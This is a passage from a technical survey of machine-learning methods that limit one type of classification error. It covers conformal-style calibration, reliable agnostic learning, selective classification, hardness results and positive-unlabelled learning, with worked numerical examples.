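Rava and Gang's main step is to show that one such gambler is enough for all the pairs. They arrange the calibration cases of a class in a single sequence, in which each case counts as an error with probability α. After any number of decisions, a pair whose true error rate is above α has made at least as many errors as the sequence contains up to that point. A bad pair can therefore pass only if the gambler's money crosses c at some point, so the probability of that crossing bounds the probability that any bad pair passes. Rava and Gang compute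 the crossing probability exactly, which gives a lower c than Ville's inequality and lets more pairs pass.

The procedure then combines the passing pairs by taking the largest lower threshold and the smallest upper one. If the two cross, it uses only the upper one, which leaves no case undecided. The combined pair also passes, and it leaves no more cases undecided than any other passing pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, both true error rates are within their limits.

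This requires modestly more data. With δ at 5%, each class is allowed a failure probability of about 2.5%, so a 5% limit on error needs at least 72 calibration cases from each class, while the umbrella algorithm needs at least 59 from one class.

#### What happened in simulations and on real records

One of Rava and Gang's simulations uses two normal curves as far apart as in the running example, with 500 calibration cases per class and a 10% limit on both errors. Their method left 42.2% of cases undecided on average, more than twice the unavoidable 19.4%. Part of the difference arises because the method is more cautious than it needs to be. Across all the separations they tried, it broke a limit in at most 0.5% of 5,000 repetitions, although the tolerance was 5%.

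They compared it with a method by Mohamed Ndaoud, Peter Radchenko and Rava (2026), who studied the same two error rates, worked out the ideal rules and set thresholds using the error rates in the sample. That method left fewer cases undecided but broke at least one limit in 49.5% to 77.3% of repetitions. Limiting the error rates in the sample fails about as often here as with a single threshold.

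Rava and Gang also used records that the news organization ProPublica compiled on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The data cover 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida, of whom 2,809 had a recorded reoffence within two years. In each of 1,000 random partitions, they trained a logistic regression on 500 people, calibrated on 4,000 and tested on the remaining 1,672. The model used age, the number of prior offences and the COMPAS score. Rava and Gang set the same limit on labelling a non-reoffender as a reoffender and on the reverse, so it makes no difference here which error counts as catastrophic.

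| Limit on both errors | People left undecided (mean) | 95th percentile of test error, non-reoffenders | 95th percentile of test error, reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.8% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| 25% | 64.0% | 24.6% | 24.5% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 29.7% | 29.4% |

With a 25% limit, the umbrella algorithm gave everyone a label and generally kept the error on non-reoffenders below 25%, but its error on reoffenders was well above that. Two versions of Learn then Test, a general calibration method, left most people undecided: 74.2% with the version that corrects for the number of pairs it tests, and 79.0% with the version that tests them in a fixed order. With a 20% limit, Rava and Gang's method gave no answer to anyone in 570 of the 1,000 partitions.

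The partitions are different splits of the same 6,172 people, and Rava and Gang chose the model and the sample sizes after exploring the same data. The experiment is good evidence that the calibration works when future cases resemble past ones, but it can't show how well the method would work in another county. On records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, the same method left 87.6% of cases undecided with a 15% limit and 13.5% with a 30% limit.

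Even a limit that allows one in four labels to be wrong left nearly two-thirds of the people in Broward County without an answer. Someone still has to decide those cases, and neither limit covers that person's errors.

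## What can be promised when no available rule fits the data perfectly?

The umbrella algorithm keeps the false-positive rate under its limit whether or not any rule is perfect, but it doesn't guarantee how many safe cases the resulting rule approves. Reliable agnostic learning, which Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2009, gives guarantees about both kinds of error. It assumes nothing about why the rules in the class fail, so its guarantees hold even if some labels are wrong.

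In the example of the reactor with the side reaction, suppose all temperatures from 50 to 90 degrees are equally likely, and the safe ones run from 60 to 82, except for a dangerous band from 69 to 71. Half of all cases are then safe. The hypothesis class contains every interval and the rule that rejects everything, so no rule in it classifies every case correctly. The interval with the fewest errors is 60 to 82, which approves every safe case but also the dangerous band, a tenth of the unsafe cases. The best interval without false positives is 71 to 82, which approves 55% of the safe cases.

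With probability at least 1 − δ, a positive-reliable learner does at most ε worse than the second interval on each kind of error. That interval, from 71 to 82, wrongly rejects 22.5% of all cases. With ε at 1%, the learner approves an unsafe case in at most 1% of decisions and rejects a safe one in at most 23.5%, so it approves at least 53% of the safe cases. These bounds hold only for cases from the same distribution as the training examples.

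### Relabelling the safe examples

An agnostic learner nearly matches the lowest total error of any rule in its class, so it would tend to choose the interval from 60 to 82. Kalai and colleagues show how to make any such learner positive-reliable by relabeling each safe training example "unsafe" with probability 1/2 − ε/4 and leaving the labels of unsafe examples unchanged.

To see the effect, let p be the share of cases that are safe, and let FP and FN be a rule's joint error probabilities under the original labels. Its errors on the new labels come from three groups:

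- unsafe cases that it approves, which contribute FP as before;
- safe cases that it approves, which become errors if their label changes and contribute (1/2 − ε/4)(p − FN);
- safe cases that it rejects, which remain errors if their label survives and contribute (1/2 + ε/4)FN.

The sum is

new error = FP + (ε/2) × FN + (1/2 − ε/4) × p.

The last term is the same for every rule, so minimizing the new error means giving a false positive 2/ε times the weight of a false negative. Approving a safe case reduces the new error only a little, because its label is now "safe" only slightly more than half the time, while approving an unsafe case adds as much error as before.

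The agnostic learner must come within ε²/2 of the lowest new error. Let h be the rule it returns, and let opt be the false-negative probability of the best rule without false positives. Comparing the two rules gives

FP(h) + (ε/2) × FN(h) ≤ (ε/2) × opt + ε²/2.

Since FP(h) can't be negative, we can drop it and divide by ε/2, which leaves FN(h) ≤ opt + ε. If we drop the FN(h) term instead, then because opt is at most 1, we get FP(h) ≤ ε/2 + ε²/2 ≤ ε. These are the two guarantees the definition requires.

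When ε is 1%, the procedure relabels 49.75% of the safe examples, weights a false positive 200 times as heavily as a false negative, and needs an agnostic learner accurate to 0.005%. The number of examples an agnostic learner needs generally grows as one over the square of the accuracy, which here means 1/ε⁴. A learner could instead consider only rules with no false positives in its sample and pick the one that rejects the fewest safe examples. This direct search needs a number of examples proportional to about 1/ε², roughly 40,000 times fewer when ε is 1%, but it may take far too long to run. Relabelling works with any existing agnostic algorithm. It leaves the distribution of cases unchanged, so this includes algorithms that can handle only one distribution.

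### Full reliability

A learner can also run the procedure with the classes swapped to find a rule with almost no false negatives. In the reactor example, the best such rule is the interval from 60 to 82, the smallest one that contains every safe temperature. A fully reliable learner trains both rules and answers only when they agree. Its ideal answers are "safe" from 71 to 82, "unsafe" below 60 and above 82, and "don't know" from 60 to 71, which covers 27.5% of cases.

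The combined classifier says "safe" only when the first rule does, so any error there is one of that rule's rare false positives. Likewise, any error when it says "unsafe" is one of the second rule's rare false negatives. If each learner runs with ε/4 in place of ε, the total error is at most ε/2. When the two rules disagree, one of them must be wrong, which limits how often the classifier abstains. In *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, Kanade and Thaler (2014) state that, for arbitrary distributions, a learner that can handle a class in both one-sided versions can also handle it with full reliability, abstaining at most ε more often than the best error-free pair of rules.

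### When the only reliable rule rejects everything

These guarantees are only as useful as the rules they compare the learner with. In the example with two normal curves, every threshold approves some unsafe cases, so the only positive-reliable rule rejects everything, and a learner that also rejects everything satisfies the definition. With ε at 1%, the definition permits false positives in 1% of decisions. If half the cases are unsafe, a threshold of 2.05 stays within that limit and approves 48% of the safe cases, but the definition doesn't require the learner to find it.

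A rule that approves every safe case but makes one false positive in a million decisions isn't positive-reliable, so a learner doesn't have to match it. A user can't determine from any finite sample whether a rule's false-positive probability is exactly zero or one in a billion, and so can't know which rules the guarantee refers to.

The relabelling procedure does better than the definition requires, because its inequality holds for a comparison with any rule c in the class:

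FN(h) ≤ FN(c) + (2/ε) × FP(c) + ε.

With ε at 1%, the bound multiplies a rule's false positive rate by 200. For the rule with one false positive in a million, this adds only 0.02 percentage points, so the learner must nearly match it. The interval from 60 to 82 has a false positive rate of 5%, which adds 1,000 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. On the two normal curves, a weight of 200 corresponds to a threshold of 3.65, which approves only about 5% of safe cases.

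In tolerant reliability, the user sets one limit on the joint false-positive probability and another on the joint false-negative probability, and the learner must be nearly as accurate as the most accurate classifier that stays within both. Kalai and colleagues prove that this is possible for "halfspace sandwiches", which label one slice of the space safe, another unsafe and the part between them "don't know". They assume that cases are spread uniformly over a ball, and their algorithm's running time grows exponentially in 1/ε.

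Their learner may exceed each limit by ε, so a user who needs a strict limit has to set it ε lower. The outcome can also change abruptly with the limit. In the reactor example, a limit of 5% on false positives allows the interval from 60 to 82, but a lower limit allows nothing better than a limit of zero does, because an interval that covers both safe ranges must also include the whole dangerous band.

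### Agreeing with the best rule

The perfect selective classifier also fails here. Once the data include a safe run at 65 degrees, a dangerous one at 70 and a safe one at 75, no interval fits them, so the version space is empty. In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that in the worst case every rule in the class makes errors on every part of the input space. They therefore require only that the classifier do at least as well as the best rule in the class on the cases it answers.

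In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) require a selective classifier to agree, whenever it answers, with the available rule that has the fewest total errors. They call such a classifier pointwise-competitive. Their low-error selective strategy replaces the version space, the set of rules that fit the data perfectly, with a larger set of rules.

1. Find the rule with the fewest errors on the n training examples.
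2. Keep every rule whose error rate on the sample is within a fixed margin of that rule's.
3. Answer if all the kept rules agree, and otherwise abstain.

For a class of VC dimension d, the margin is

4 × √((2d ln(2en/d) + ln(8/δ)) / n).

With high probability, every rule's error rate in the sample is within half this margin of its true error rate. The best rule, meaning the one with the lowest true error rate, then has a sample error rate at most the full margin above that of the winner in step 1, so step 2 keeps it. Wherever all the kept rules agree, their prediction therefore matches the best rule's.

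In the reactor example, with δ at 5%, the strategy gives approximately the following results.

| Training examples | Margin (percentage points) | Share of "don't know" answers | Answer at 70 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27.1 | 100% | don't know |
| 100,000 | 9.4 | 38% | safe |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 13% | safe |
| 10,000,000 | 1.1 | 4% | safe |

Approving 70 degrees is a catastrophic error, but it doesn't break the guarantee, because the best interval and every interval nearly as good also approve it. More data only makes the classifier more certain to copy the best interval's mistake. Copying can be far worse when unsafe cases are rare, because the most accurate rule may then approve nearly all of them, as it does on the two normal curves.

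A user could run the strategy on data relabelled so that the best rule is the one with the lowest error when false positives are weighted by 2/ε. That rule's joint false-positive probability is at most ε/2, because otherwise rejecting everything would score better. In the reactor example, the classifier would then copy the interval from 71 to 82 and stop approving 70 degrees. But the margin would have to be very small. With ε at 1%, the error of the interval from 60 to 69 on the relabelled data is only 0.025 percentage points higher than the best rule's, and the formula requires more than 25 billion examples to give a margin smaller than that. Until then, the classifier would never label anything safe.

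### Testing one case at a time

The rules within the margin cannot all be listed, but El-Yaniv and Wiener show that two fits are enough to decide whether to classify a case. The first finds the rule with the fewest errors on the sample. The second does the same among rules that give the new case the opposite label. They call the second rule's error rate minus the first's the disbelief index. If it exceeds the margin, the classifier answers, and otherwise it abstains.

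Finding the rule with the fewest errors is hard, so the experiments approximated it with support vector machines, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers. They compared ranking test cases by disbelief index with the usual ranking by distance from the boundary, on six medical data sets with 100 training examples each time. At the same coverage, the disbelief index gave lower error on five data sets and about the same on the sixth. On the Pima data set, the usual method never got below 8% error however many cases it declined, while the error with the disbelief index fell steadily to zero.

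These results support the ranking but not the guarantee. With 100 examples, the theoretical margin is over 100 percentage points even for a single measurement, so the guaranteed version would decline every case. The experiments also measured total error, which doesn't show how many of the mistakes were false positives.

### The disagreement coefficient

How often the classifier abstains depends on how widely the kept rules disagree, which Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient measures. The distance between two rules is the share of cases on which they give different answers. For each distance r above some minimum, we can find the share of cases on which at least two rules within r of the best one disagree, and divide that share by r. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios.

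The disagreement coefficient is at most 2 for thresholds, because moving the threshold past a share r of cases in either direction affects at most a share 2r in total. With N equally likely bottles, of which at most one is poisoned, it can be as large as N. The rule that every bottle is safe differs from each other rule on only a share 1/N of cases, but every bottle is called poisoned by one of those other rules. A learner can then be almost certain of the best rule and still have to abstain on every bottle.

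Wiener and El-Yaniv bound the abstention rate by the disagreement coefficient times a distance that shrinks as data accumulate. Their proof requires a Bernstein condition, under which rules nearly as accurate as the best one also give nearly the same answers. Without it, a rule could be nearly as accurate as the best one but err on entirely different cases, and it could remain in the kept set for a long time.

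*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* drops this condition and uses a narrower margin when the best rule has a low error rate R. The abstention rate is at most the disagreement coefficient times the sum of 2R and a term that vanishes with more data. Since this bound doesn't fall to zero, the classifier may keep abstaining however much data it gets.

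The same paper gives an example where this happens. Cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all of them are unsafe. The class has two rules, one that approves the lowest 10% of cases and one that approves the highest 10%. Each errs on 10% of cases, so they tie for best, and a pointwise-competitive classifier has to agree with both whenever it gives a label. It therefore abstains on 20% of cases however much data it sees, even though every label it has seen on them was "unsafe".

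A slowly growing coefficient is also necessary for the abstention rate to fall quickly. Suppose another rule differs from the best one on a share 1/n of cases, including some case x. A sample of n examples has at least a 1 in 4 chance of containing none of the cases on which they differ. When that happens, we can't tell from the data which rule is better, so a pointwise-competitive classifier has to abstain on x. If many cases are like x, every such classifier must abstain often.

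### Choosing the region as well as the rule

A rule that is inaccurate overall may be very accurate on part of the input space. Huang and Juba (2025), in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification With Halfspaces*, object that earlier agnostic methods don't guarantee an error close to the lowest possible on the cases they answer. In conditional classification, the learner chooses both a rule and a region in which to use it, and is compared with the pair that has the lowest error inside its region. The region must contain at least a set share of cases, because a rule used on an empty region would never make an error.

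To find the region, Huang and Juba's algorithm takes each candidate rule in turn, marks every example the rule gets wrong, and looks for a halfspace that contains few marked examples. This search is one-sided because including a marked example is an error, but leaving out an unmarked one is not, as long as the region is large enough. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary boundary and rotates it step by step away from the marked examples inside the region, ignoring those outside. If the only candidate rule is "approve", the marked examples are the unsafe ones, and the resulting region contains few unsafe cases.

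Huang and Juba's guarantee applies when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the region's boundary passes through the centre, so the region always contains half the cases. If the best pair errs on a share ε of the cases inside its region, the algorithm finds a pair that errs on a share of at most about √ε, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and they describe it as the first such algorithm with a provable guarantee relative to the best pair.

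The square root greatly weakens the guarantee when errors are rare. With the constants in Huang and Juba's analysis, if the best error is 0.01% of cases, the guarantee is about 4.4%, which is nearly 9% of the cases in the region. If the best error is 1%, the guarantee is 37%, which is of little use when the region holds only 50% of cases. The number of examples also grows with 1/ε⁶, so an ε of 0.01% requires more than 10²⁴. Huang and Juba say that the square root is probably not the best possible. But they also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for general halfspaces no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a small additive error of the best pair.

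They see the restriction to boundaries through the centre as the main drawback, because conditional classification is most useful when the learner can pick out a minority of cases. If only a tenth of the operating conditions in a plant are safe, any region that contains half of all conditions is at least 80% unsafe.

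## Is avoiding one error computationally easier than minimising all errors?

A learner could find a positive-reliable rule by trying every rule in its class, which needs few examples but may take impossibly long. Suppose the class contains every checklist of conditions on n yes-or-no features. A checklist can require each feature to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so there are 3ⁿ checklists, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features and 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of checklists, so going from 20 features to 100 takes about five times as many examples, but there are about 10³⁸ times as many checklists to try.

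Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its steps grow no faster than a fixed power of n and 1/ε. By this measure, reliable learning lies between two other models. It is no harder than agnostic learning, because relabelling some safe examples turns any agnostic learner into a reliable one. It is also no easier than PAC learning. If some rule in the class is perfect, that rule has no false positives and no false negatives, so a reliable learner must keep both errors below ε and its total error is at most 2ε. (PQ learning, a model for inputs that change after training, is equivalent to reliable learning, so its difficulty is the same.)

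### Any condition or all conditions

Reliable learning is easy for disjunctions, rules that approve a case if it meets at least one condition on a list. Like the checklist learner, Kanade and Thaler's learner starts with every possible condition, but it removes each one that an unsafe example meets. The best disjunction without false positives contains only conditions that no unsafe case meets, so the learner keeps them all and approves every case that this disjunction approves. It needs a number of examples proportional to n/ε².

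This algorithm doesn't use the safe examples, so it doesn't matter how many of them fit no disjunction. An agnostic learner has to balance errors on the safe examples against errors on the unsafe ones. The fastest agnostic method that Kanade and Thaler cite for disjunctions takes about 2^√n time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

Checklists, or conjunctions, are much harder. An efficient reliable learner for them would solve the famous open problem of PAC learning DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas. A DNF formula is a set of checklists that approves any case that passes at least one of them.

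Suppose the correct rule consists of ten checklists. One of them must cover at least a tenth of the safe cases, and it covers no unsafe ones, so a reliable learner would return a rule that approves nearly a tenth of the safe cases and almost no unsafe ones. We could set aside the cases this rule approves, run the learner again on the rest, and repeat. After about 44 rounds, less than 1% of the safe cases would remain, and approving whatever any of the 44 rules approves would closely match the correct rule. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that learns such rules this accurately for every distribution. The fastest algorithm that Kanade and Thaler cite, by Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio, takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) time.

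In 2009, Kalai and colleagues gave a polynomial-time reliable learner for DNF formulas that works when all combinations of features are equally likely (the uniform distribution) and the learner can ask for the label of any case it chooses. They showed that an agnostic learner for single rules is enough to reliably learn disjunctions of those rules. In 2014, Kanade and Thaler still called agnostic learning of DNF formulas under the uniform distribution a notorious open problem.

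Banning false positives helps because a learner can then judge each part of a formula separately. Suppose a formula approves a case if any of its ten checklists does. All ten approve the same unsafe cases, which make up 5% of all cases, and each also approves a different 2% that are safe. The formula makes fewer errors than rejecting everything, because the safe cases it approves make up 20% of the total and the unsafe ones only 5%. But each checklist alone makes more errors than rejecting everything, so a learner that looks for one good checklist at a time would find none. If the formula has no false positives, neither does any of its checklists, and each one is worth adding by itself.

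### Polynomials with one free side

Kanade and Thaler extended this advantage to other classes by approximating their rules with polynomials. If each feature is +1 when on and −1 when off, a polynomial of degree d in n features is a weighted sum of about n^d products of features. A learner can fit the weights with linear programming, so the running time depends on the degree needed to approximate the rules in the class.

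For agnostic learning, the polynomial has to be close to +1 on every case the rule approves and close to −1 on every case it rejects. Kanade and Thaler need only a one-sided approximation, which must still be close to −1 on the rejected cases but can be as large as it likes on the approved ones. For a disjunction, the polynomial

−1 + 2 × (number of conditions met)

is enough. It equals −1 if the case meets no condition and is at least 1 otherwise, and its degree is only one. The two-sided version needs a degree of about √n. For a checklist of all n features, the extra freedom gains nothing. The rule approves a single combination of features, so if the polynomial is very large there, we can shrink it until it equals 1 and get a two-sided approximation.

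The algorithm chooses the polynomial p as follows.

1. Require p to be at most −1 + ε on every unsafe example.
2. Limit the sum of the absolute values of its weights to a fixed number W.
3. Among the polynomials that remain, minimize the total hinge loss on the safe examples. The hinge loss is 1 − p if p is below 1, and zero otherwise.

Unlike the usual absolute-error loss, the hinge loss doesn't penalize a polynomial p for being far above 1. The final rule approves cases with p above 1, rejects those with p below −1, and decides at random in between, with a higher chance of approval for higher p. A threshold set on fresh examples can replace the random choice.

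A majority function labels a case positive when most of a chosen group of features are on. It has a one-sided approximation of degree only about √n, built from Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 over an interval and then rise very steeply. Kanade and Thaler can therefore learn majorities in about 2^√n time, even with full reliability, where the classifier abstains instead of making either error. They knew of no agnostic algorithm substantially faster than 2ⁿ.

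This is a large theoretical gain, but 2^√n is about 10³⁰ for 10,000 features, ignoring the logarithmic factors. The guarantee also requires many examples. For a disjunction of five conditions over 20 features, with ε at 10%, the general formula gives about 1.5 billion, while the strike-out method needs a few thousand.

A learner can also use fewer examples by computing for longer. Learning DNF formulas of moderate size over n features with a polynomial of degree d above √n takes about n^d time but only about 2^(n/d) examples. With 10,000 features, raising the degree from 100 to 1,000 cuts the number of examples from about 2¹⁰⁰ to about 2¹⁰, but multiplies the computing time by about 10³⁶⁰⁰.

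The method's speed depends on which error the user wants to avoid. For DNF formulas, avoiding false positives takes about 2^√n time. Avoiding false negatives takes the same method at least about 2^(n^(2/3)) time, because some formulas need polynomials of degree about n^(2/3). The method also does not speed up learning of halfspaces in general, because some halfspaces with very large weights need a degree proportional to n even for a one-sided approximation.

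Goel, Kanade, Klivans and Thaler applied reliable learning to numerical outputs in 2017. They studied the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a component of neural networks that outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) defines a false positive in this setting as a positive output where the true value is zero. Under that paper's definition of the goal, the learner must keep the probability of false positives below ε, and its loss is compared only with that of ReLUs that produce no false positives. For any fixed accuracy, the 2017 algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

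### Halfspaces with normally distributed inputs

*Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of a gap. Each case has d measurements drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the labels can be arbitrary. The best known agnostic algorithm for halfspaces takes time d^O(1/ε²), where O(·) hides a constant factor, and there is strong evidence that this is close to optimal.

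Reliable learning is easy if the best halfspace without false positives approves at least half of all cases. The learner looks for a boundary that leaves every unsafe example on the rejected side and approves as many cases as possible. With normal inputs, the share of cases approved depends only on how far the boundary is from the centre, so this becomes a convex optimization problem, which computers solve quickly. Few false negatives then follow from the identity

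false negatives = share of safe cases − share approved + false positives,

where every term is a share of all cases. A rule that approves as many cases as the best reliable one, with at most ε false positives, misses at most ε more safe cases. The whole procedure takes polynomial time. The evidence that agnostic learning is hard applies even to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre, so the two problems differ sharply here.

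If the best reliable halfspace approves a share α of less than half, the same optimization has a useless solution in which all the weights are zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead use a random walk.

1. Pick a random direction and place the boundary so that the halfspace approves a share α of cases. (If α is unknown, try many values.)
2. Check on data how many unsafe cases it approves. If they make up at most ε/2 of all cases, keep the halfspace.
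3. Otherwise, take the unsafe cases that it approves and average products of their measurements, with up to about log(1/α) factors in each product.
4. Use these averages to find a small set of directions that contains a noticeable part of the correct one. Pick one at random and turn the boundary slightly towards it.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller turns, and restart the whole walk many times.

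Step 3 works because no unsafe case lies on the approved side of the best reliable halfspace. The learner can therefore use the averages to tell roughly which side that is, however the other cases are labelled. It can't check whether a particular turn helped, because two very different directions can have almost the same error. Instead, it restarts until one walk happens to make enough good turns, which it can confirm by counting the unsafe cases that the final halfspace approves.

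When ε is smaller than α, the running time is about

d^O(log(1/α)) × 2^((log(1/ε))^O(log(1/α))).

The second factor doesn't depend on d. When α is very small, a smaller bound, 2 raised to a fixed power of 1/ε, replaces it. With 100 measurements, an α of 10%, an ε of 1% and every hidden constant set to 1, the factors are about 40,000 and 10¹⁰, while the agnostic formula gives 10^20,000. The real constants could change these numbers enormously. The algorithm also uses roughly as many examples as the formula indicates, although a search with unlimited computing time would need only about a million.

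Learning gets harder as the safe region shrinks. Reducing α to 0.1% raises the first factor from 40,000 to about 6.5 × 10¹³. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Their bound covers statistical-query algorithms, which see only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. Most standard learning methods can work this way. When ε is less than α/3, any such algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that estimating them takes about d^Ω(log(1/α)) examples, where Ω(·) again hides a constant.

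The proof constructs a distribution in which a purely safe region, containing a fraction α of the examples, lies along an unknown direction. It assigns the remaining labels so that the safe and unsafe cases both have the same low-degree averages as random noise. An algorithm that relies only on those averages can't distinguish this distribution from one whose labels are coin flips. The bound doesn't rule out algorithms that use the examples in other ways.

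### If the best rule also approves unsafe cases

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) uses "positive-reliable learning" for a more demanding goal than the 2009 definition. The learner must return a halfspace whose boundary passes through the centre, and the share of its approved cases that are unsafe must be nearly as low as for the best such halfspace. This requirement applies even if the best such halfspace approves many unsafe cases.

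They show that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the best share, for any c above zero. When d, the number of measurements, is a million, that margin is up to about 27 percentage points. The result covers halfspaces through the centre, which their earlier hardness result didn't. It assumes that Learning With Errors (LWE) is hard, a common assumption in cryptography. In LWE, each of many random vectors comes with a number, and the task is to tell whether the numbers are random or were made by multiplying each vector by the same hidden vector, adding a little noise and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number.

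Huang and Juba turn such a problem into a classification problem by labelling a case safe if its remainder is in the lower half of the range. If there is a hidden vector, the safe and unsafe cases form alternating stripes. The halfspace that starts at the centre and extends in that vector's direction begins with a safe stripe. Because a normal distribution thins out away from the centre, each safe stripe contains slightly more cases than the unsafe one after it, so slightly more than half of the cases this halfspace approves are safe. If the numbers are random, every halfspace is exactly 50% safe. An algorithm that could find the slightly better halfspace would therefore solve the LWE problem.

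A rule like this is unsuitable for avoiding catastrophes, since almost half of the cases it approves are unsafe. Under the 2009 definition, a learner can reject everything on these stripes, because no halfspace is reliable. If some halfspace through the centre has no false positives, the convex optimization described above finds a nearly perfect one in polynomial time. The hardness result therefore applies only when even the best rule approves unsafe cases.

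### How large the gap is

The table compares these results. "About" ignores logarithmic factors in exponents, and the DNF rows assume formulas of moderate size.

| Class | Inputs | Goal | Running time achieved | Evidence of hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctions | any | reliable | polynomial | none |
| Checklists | any | reliable | about 2^√n | polynomial time would allow PAC learning of DNF |
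| DNF formulas | any | reliable | about 2^√n | at least as hard as PAC learning of DNF |
| DNF formulas | uniform, with queries | reliable | polynomial | none |
| Majorities | any | fully reliable | about 2^√n | only limits of the polynomial method |
| Halfspaces approving at least half of cases | normal | reliable | polynomial | none |
| Halfspaces approving a share α below half | normal | reliable | d^O(log(1/α)) times a factor without d | d^Ω(log(1/α)) for statistical queries |
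| Halfspaces | normal | agnostic | d^O(1/ε²) | close to matching, for statistical queries and under cryptographic assumptions |
| Halfspaces through the centre | normal | lowest unsafe share among approvals | polynomial for an unsafe share of about √ε, if the best is ε | no polynomial time within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), under LWE |

For halfspaces with normally distributed inputs, there is a strong case that avoiding one kind of error is computationally easier than minimising all errors, though it depends on the assumptions behind the agnostic lower bounds. For majorities and DNF formulas, we can only compare known algorithms, and someone may yet find a faster agnostic one.

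A reliable learner can ignore any rule that makes a few false positives, so the gap also doesn't mean that a user can get the same rule with less computation. Huang and Juba's result shows that relaxing the goal to include those rules can make the problem hard again.

The fast algorithms also depend on the unsafe examples being labelled correctly. Every case with 20 yes-or-no features meets exactly 20 of the 40 possible conditions, so a single unsafe example makes the disjunction learner strike out half the list. If that example is really a safe case with the wrong label, the learner may strike out every condition it needed.

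## What can be learned from verified examples and unlabelled data?

The fast reliable learners need correctly labelled unsafe examples, and many records contain none. For example, a plant's inspectors might have confirmed that a few hundred runs were safe, while nobody checked the thousands of others in its log. Learning from such records is called PU learning, for "positive and unlabelled". A learner could ignore the unchecked runs and approve only the closure of the verified ones, but for many classes that closure contains little else.

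The unlabelled cases form the pool, and p is the share of the pool that is safe. Most methods assume that the inspectors picked the verified cases at random from all the safe ones. The verified cases are then representative of safe cases in general, and any part of the pool that safe cases don't account for must come from unsafe ones.

### From "verified" to "safe"

Suppose that every safe case has the same chance c of verification and that no unsafe case ever passes. A learner can train an ordinary classifier to predict which cases carry a verification mark. Its predicted probability for a case x is then

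Pr(verified | x) = c × Pr(safe | x).

Elkan and Noto (2008) pointed out in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that these predictions equal the true probabilities of being positive multiplied by a constant, c. The classifier therefore ranks cases correctly even if c is unknown, but a user who wants to approve only cases that are 99% likely to be safe has to divide the predictions by c. If c is 20%, a case with a 15% chance of verification is 75% likely to be safe.

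One simple estimate of c is the classifier's average prediction on verified cases. It is correct only if every safe case is recognizably safe, with Pr(safe | x) equal to 1. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, call that assumption unrealistic. The resulting error is dangerous because it makes cases look safer than they are. With the two normal curves and equal class shares, the average is only 0.775 × c. A user who divides by 15.5% instead of 20% would conclude the case above is 97% likely to be safe.

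### A false-positive rate without any unsafe examples

Suppose a rule approves a share U of the pool and a share T of the verified cases. Since a share p of the pool is safe, U is a weighted average of T and the false-positive rate F:

U = p × T + (1 − p) × F.

Solving for F gives

F = (U − p × T) / (1 − p).

*Classification with asymmetric label noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) derives a more general version for data in which both sets of labels contain errors. The formula gives the false-positive rate even though the learner has never seen a case it knew to be unsafe, but the result depends heavily on p. Suppose a rule approves 91% of the pool and 99% of the verified cases.

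| Assumed safe share of the pool (p) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 59% |
| 85% | 46% |
| 88% | 32% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 91% | 10% |
| 91.9% | 0.2% |

When a rule approves a larger share of verified cases than of the pool, the formula gives a lower false-positive rate for a higher p, so a user who overestimates p underestimates that rate. If p is really 88% and the user believes it is 90%, the rule approves nearly one in three unsafe cases instead of the one in five the user expects.

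Sampling error matters too, because the formula divides a small difference by 1 − p. With 1,000 verified cases, 1,000 pool cases and p known to be exactly 90%, the estimate of 19% has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 90,000 verified cases and 90,000 pool cases.

### Training on the rewritten error

The same identity lets a learner train without unsafe examples. A rule's total error is the share of all cases that are safe but rejected, plus the share that are unsafe but approved:

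total error = p × (1 − T) + (U − p × T).

Given p, the learner can estimate every term from the verified cases and the pool. The total rearranges to 2p(1 − T) + U − p, so minimizing it amounts to cost-sensitive learning that treats the whole pool as unsafe and weights each kind of mistake suitably. In training, a smooth loss usually replaces the count of errors.

Kiryo and colleagues found that this method fails with flexible models. A large neural network can memorize its training data, approving every verified example and rejecting every example in the pool. Then T is 100% and U is zero, so the estimated total error is −p, although an error rate can't be negative. Such a network will do badly on new examples. To fix this, they replace U − p × T with zero whenever it is negative.

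One experiment compared the original and corrected estimates on telling even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. With the original estimate, the final test loss was higher than for an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. With the corrected estimate, it was lower than both. Enough unlabelled data can therefore help more than a few labelled examples of the missing class.

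For a fixed rule, the correction can only raise the estimated error, so on average the estimate errs on the cautious side. But an estimate of exactly zero false positives may mean that the model has overfitted or that the user's p is too high, so it doesn't show that the rule is safe.

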